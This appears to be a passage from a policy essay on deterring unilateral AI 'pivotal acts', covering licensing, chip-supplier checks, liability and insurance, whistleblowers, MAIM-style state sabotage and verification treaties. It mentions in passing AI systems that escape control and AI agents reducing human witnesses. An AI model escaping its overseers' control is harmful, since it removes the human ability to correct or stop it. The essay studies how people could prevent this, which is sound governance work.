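A legislature could punish the steps that come before the decisive one, while officials can still reach those responsible. It might outlaw starting a large training run (the computation that produces a model) without a licence, hiding one from inspectors, or leaving AI systems in sole charge of AI research. China's law on edited embryos similarly allows punishment once an embryo is implanted, before any birth.

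If officials can punish the preparatory step whether or not the later act succeeds, a smaller penalty is enough to deter the actor. The condition for deterrence becomes pF > sG, so at s = 0.6 and p = 0.5 the penalty has to exceed 120 instead of 300. If catching the actor also stops the project, the actor gains only if it isn't caught, and the penalty has to exceed only 60.

Deciding which step to prohibit is harder. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw that a precise threshold, such as a score on a particular test, becomes a poorer measure of the danger it is meant to capture. One former researcher at a leading lab called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".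 Others worried that early red lines would hold back useful work.

A threshold based on computing power, such as the 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, has a similar weakness. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a training run of about 6 × 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one trained at the threshold today, and the law would not cover it. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that abilities advance together. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, so there may be no separate step to forbid.

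A licence handles these problems better than a criminal ban does, because the number only determines who has to apply. An official can then review each project, and the regulator can lower the number as algorithms improve. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that much of the law relies on loose terms such as "reasonable" and still constrains people. Such terms work for licence conditions, but courts are less willing to imprison someone under a vague rule. A workable offence would therefore be simple, such as training without a licence or lying to get one. It would not stop a licensed developer from taking a dangerous step that the regulator had failed to foresee.

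### Chip and cloud suppliers

Chip makers and cloud companies could refuse unlicensed customers, much as the launch broker Spaceflight began refusing unlicensed satellites. This would make unilateral action less likely to succeed, even when the person attempting it does not fear punishment.

AI is unusually well suited to such a check. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the most advanced development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja were explaining why states can sabotage AI projects, but the same facts would make it hard for a newcomer to get around a supplier's refusal.

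Yudkowsky doubts that hardware controls can last long. GPUs are already widespread, and published improvements in algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise warns that better algorithms, and methods for splitting one training run across many sites, could make violations much harder to detect. The largest developers are also a problem, because those that own their data centres do not need a cloud provider.

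Those companies still buy new chips to keep up with their rivals, so a chip maker has some influence over them. As with satellite licences, that influence is weak against anyone who needs to act only once. Supplier checks therefore seem most useful against small developers, and while powerful models still need a lot of hardware.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the idea much further, suggesting that chip makers could sell the most advanced chips preferentially, and perhaps one day exclusively, to a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments. A lone start-up would then find it very hard to compete, and the partnership would have less reason to cut corners on safety. But the partnership could itself take a drastic step without the consent of countries outside it, and no other supplier or customer would be well placed to stop it.

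### Directors, engineers and whistleblowers

A fine on a company costs its shareholders money and may not affect the people who made the decision. A law could make directors and senior engineers personally liable if they knowingly hide a dangerous project or approve one without a licence. A company with few assets may be hard to deter with fines, but its managers can still lose their careers or go to prison. Research on corporate crime suggests that regulators deter individuals more reliably than companies.

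Personal liability could also drive away cautious engineers, who may refuse a job that carries a risk of prison and leave it to someone who is sure the project will succeed. Limiting liability to lies and concealment would reduce this problem, because a careful engineer who reports honestly would have little to fear, but it would not help deter a founder who expects to save the world.

Whistleblowers make punishment more likely and can raise the alarm before the act. If 50 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. Protecting people from dismissal and lawsuits makes each of them more likely to report, and California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers.

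The estimate is probably too hopeful for a pivotal act. A company planning one would choose staff who share its aims, so their decisions about whether to report it would not be independent. AI also reduces the number of witnesses. AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building AI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). If only ten people knew about the project, the chance of a report would fall to about 26%. Records of the agents' work that staff could not alter might replace some of the missing witnesses, provided someone outside the company read them.

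### Liability, insurance and judgment-proof developers

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, and it could apply without a list of forbidden actions. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argued that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators had proper powers.

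Weil, a law professor at Touro University, favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares advanced AI with wild animals and dynamite, whose owners already face this rule. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil notes that state legislatures could tell their courts to apply strict liability to some kinds of AI harm.

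The main obstacle to deterrence is what the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in the 1980s. A company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care. It also has little reason to buy insurance, because the insurance would mostly compensate victims the company could never have paid itself. An AI disaster could bankrupt almost any developer. In Noema's example, an AI system kills a million people. The developer would go bankrupt and its insurance would run out, so it would have had no financial reason to care whether the system killed one million people or two million.

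Courts can already award punitive damages, which an offender pays on top of compensation. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil proposes that courts award them when an AI system causes a modest harm that the developer can afford to compensate, but that came close to being much worse. He would set the damages so that developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

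Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can lose only $10 billion, so its expected liability is $1 million. If the same system has a 5% chance of causing a small accident of a related kind, punitive damages of $1.98 billion after that accident would make up the missing $99 million, and the company could pay them. But if the chance of a small accident is only 0.5%, the damages would have to be $19.8 billion, almost twice what the company is worth.

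The scheme therefore fails when a catastrophe is unlikely to come with a warning, a limit Weil accepts in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute. A developer could also work on preventing small accidents without making the large one less likely, unless courts could tell how closely the two were connected. Weil accepts another limit. One lab's progress can push its rivals to move faster and take less care, and he thinks courts could not fairly or practically make the first lab pay for what its rivals do.

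He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with higher cover for models that have more dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Compulsory insurance partly solves the problem Shavell described, since the insurer has money at stake and good reason to inspect the project. But the insurer has no more reason than the bankrupt company to care about losses above the policy's limit. The requirement may still help, because a developer could not lawfully proceed if no insurer would cover it.

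Liability is a suitable deterrent for a developer that might carelessly cause a disaster it does not want. It does much less to deter someone planning a pivotal act, who expects either to succeed or to have no assets left worth suing for. Even against such a person, punitive damages and insurance have an advantage over a later lawsuit because they impose costs while courts and insurers can still collect.

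### A lawful route for urgent cases

Some developers might want to act alone because they think nobody else will act in time. A government could give them an alternative, such as an emergency body that hears secret evidence within days and can order a dangerous project to stop. Critch thinks governments and others should develop ways to destroy the hardware of an AI system that has escaped control, but that AI companies should not plan to do this themselves. He also suggests that a company could win support for regulation by demonstrating surprising abilities to neutral outsiders well before it has AGI.

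Such a route gives the actor something to lose by acting alone. If the route is worth A to the actor, the penalty F is enough to deter them when it exceeds (sG − A)/((1 − s)p). With s = 0.6, G = 100 and p = 0.5, the penalty must exceed 300 if the route is worth nothing and 100 if it is worth 40. If the route is worth 60, no penalty is needed. This fits the earlier cases, in which people mostly followed the rules when they had a quick and realistic way to get permission.

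But one commenter on Critch's essay asked what good it did to call something the UN's job if nobody could persuade the UN to care. An emergency body that usually refused requests, or took a year to answer them, would be of little use to someone who believed the world had six months left. The body would also need power over foreign projects, which no national regulator has. Even so, it might persuade developers who were unsure whether acting alone was right to ask first, which would leave fewer people who might misjudge the situation and act.

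### States and the threat of sabotage

No regulator can fine a government that takes unilateral action on AI. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described another way to restrain states, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that expected a rival to gain lasting dominance from superintelligence would threaten to sabotage the rival's project before it was finished. It would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres, with the rival able to back down at each stage.

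The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation. But retaliation punishes an attack after it happens, whereas MAIM aims to make the project fail, so it mainly lowers s in the condition above.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives one reason why retaliation may not deter a race to AGI. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D the damage if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack. Striking first pays only if the prize exceeds

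V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 10, D = 1,000 and π = 0.1, the prize would have to exceed 9,100. In the paper's model of the AGI race, the winner dominates so completely that nobody can retaliate. If the winner loses control of its system, the state that held back suffers the same ruin, so holding back offers no safety and fear of disaster does little to slow anyone down. The model depends on the winner's complete dominance, but the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence.

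#### Detection and red lines

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if each state can see what the other is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Abecassis points out that their reasoning is circular. They hope the threat of sabotage will make rivals accept inspections, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach it can detect only through those inspections.

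The main red line that Hendrycks and his colleagues propose is fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation. Abecassis thinks this line comes too late, because research at that speed might produce a decisive weapon before anyone could respond. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. He would prefer earlier limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. But with these limits, the world would lose some of the benefits of advanced AI or get them later.

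Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have suggested, without giving an exact threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for precision, but it helps less with detection, because a government must still know roughly what its rival is doing before it can decide whether to attack.

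#### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed development but did not stop it.

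Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and colleagues raised a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged. Carrying on therefore leaves it little worse off than giving in, and at least offers some chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state under threat would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger measures. The spending would be a real cost, but the stronger measures amount to a threat of wider punishment, which Abecassis considers more dangerous than sabotage alone.

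Other critics also worry about escalation. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race, but warn that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impossible. Each side could then threaten only missile strikes. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that either country might take a similar risk if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

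In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) can fail at several points even if each step seems more likely than not.

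People who favour MAIM and people who fear it would also give governments opposite advice. Delaney notes that a supporter might want data centres kept away from cities and not too well defended, so that a rival could attack them without killing many people. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals would gain less by attacking it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If both sides were resilient, a crisis would be less likely to start with an attack on a data centre, but neither could easily stop the other from finishing a dangerous project.

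In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Delaney examines how a leading state could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. He doubts that any promise made beforehand would bind a country that no longer had to fear anyone. He mentions the idea of building the promise into the AI itself, so that it would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would block attempts to build a replacement without that rule. The United States might not want to accept such a strict limit, and other countries would need a way to check that the rule was in place.

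### Treaties that rely on verification

A treaty could replace the threat of sabotage with inspections that both sides accept. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a complete draft of one. Its first article commits each member not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce superintelligence, so the draft also bans activities that "materially advance" toward it. Only members could own chips and factories that, unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence. The paper compares the treaty with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which contains an existing weapon, but the proposed treaty would prevent superintelligence from being created at all.

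*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a less restrictive system. It would combine national regulation with two international bodies, modelled on the NPT and on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Advanced development would continue, increasingly within the US-led partnership. American companies would probably prefer this to an equal ban on everyone, but China would probably find it harder to accept.

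Both systems depend on detecting cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to do this, with a past use of each and an example of how a state might evade it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that several imperfect methods could work well together. It identifies a lack of political will as a major obstacle, and suggests that good verification could make governments more willing to sign. The treaty amendment on ocean fertilisation is still not in force after 13 years, which shows how slowly governments can act even on a narrow subject, and they may not have that long to act on AI.

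Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead to a treaty, since governments are unlikely to build inspection systems until they have a strong reason. Treaties and sabotage can also overlap. The draft agreement requires members to help, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" to stop development in countries that have not joined. Yudkowsky, who wanted an international ban, said in a 2023 article that its members should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. If a nuclear-armed state stayed outside such a treaty, the members would have to choose, as under MAIM, between letting that state's project continue and risking a war to stop it.
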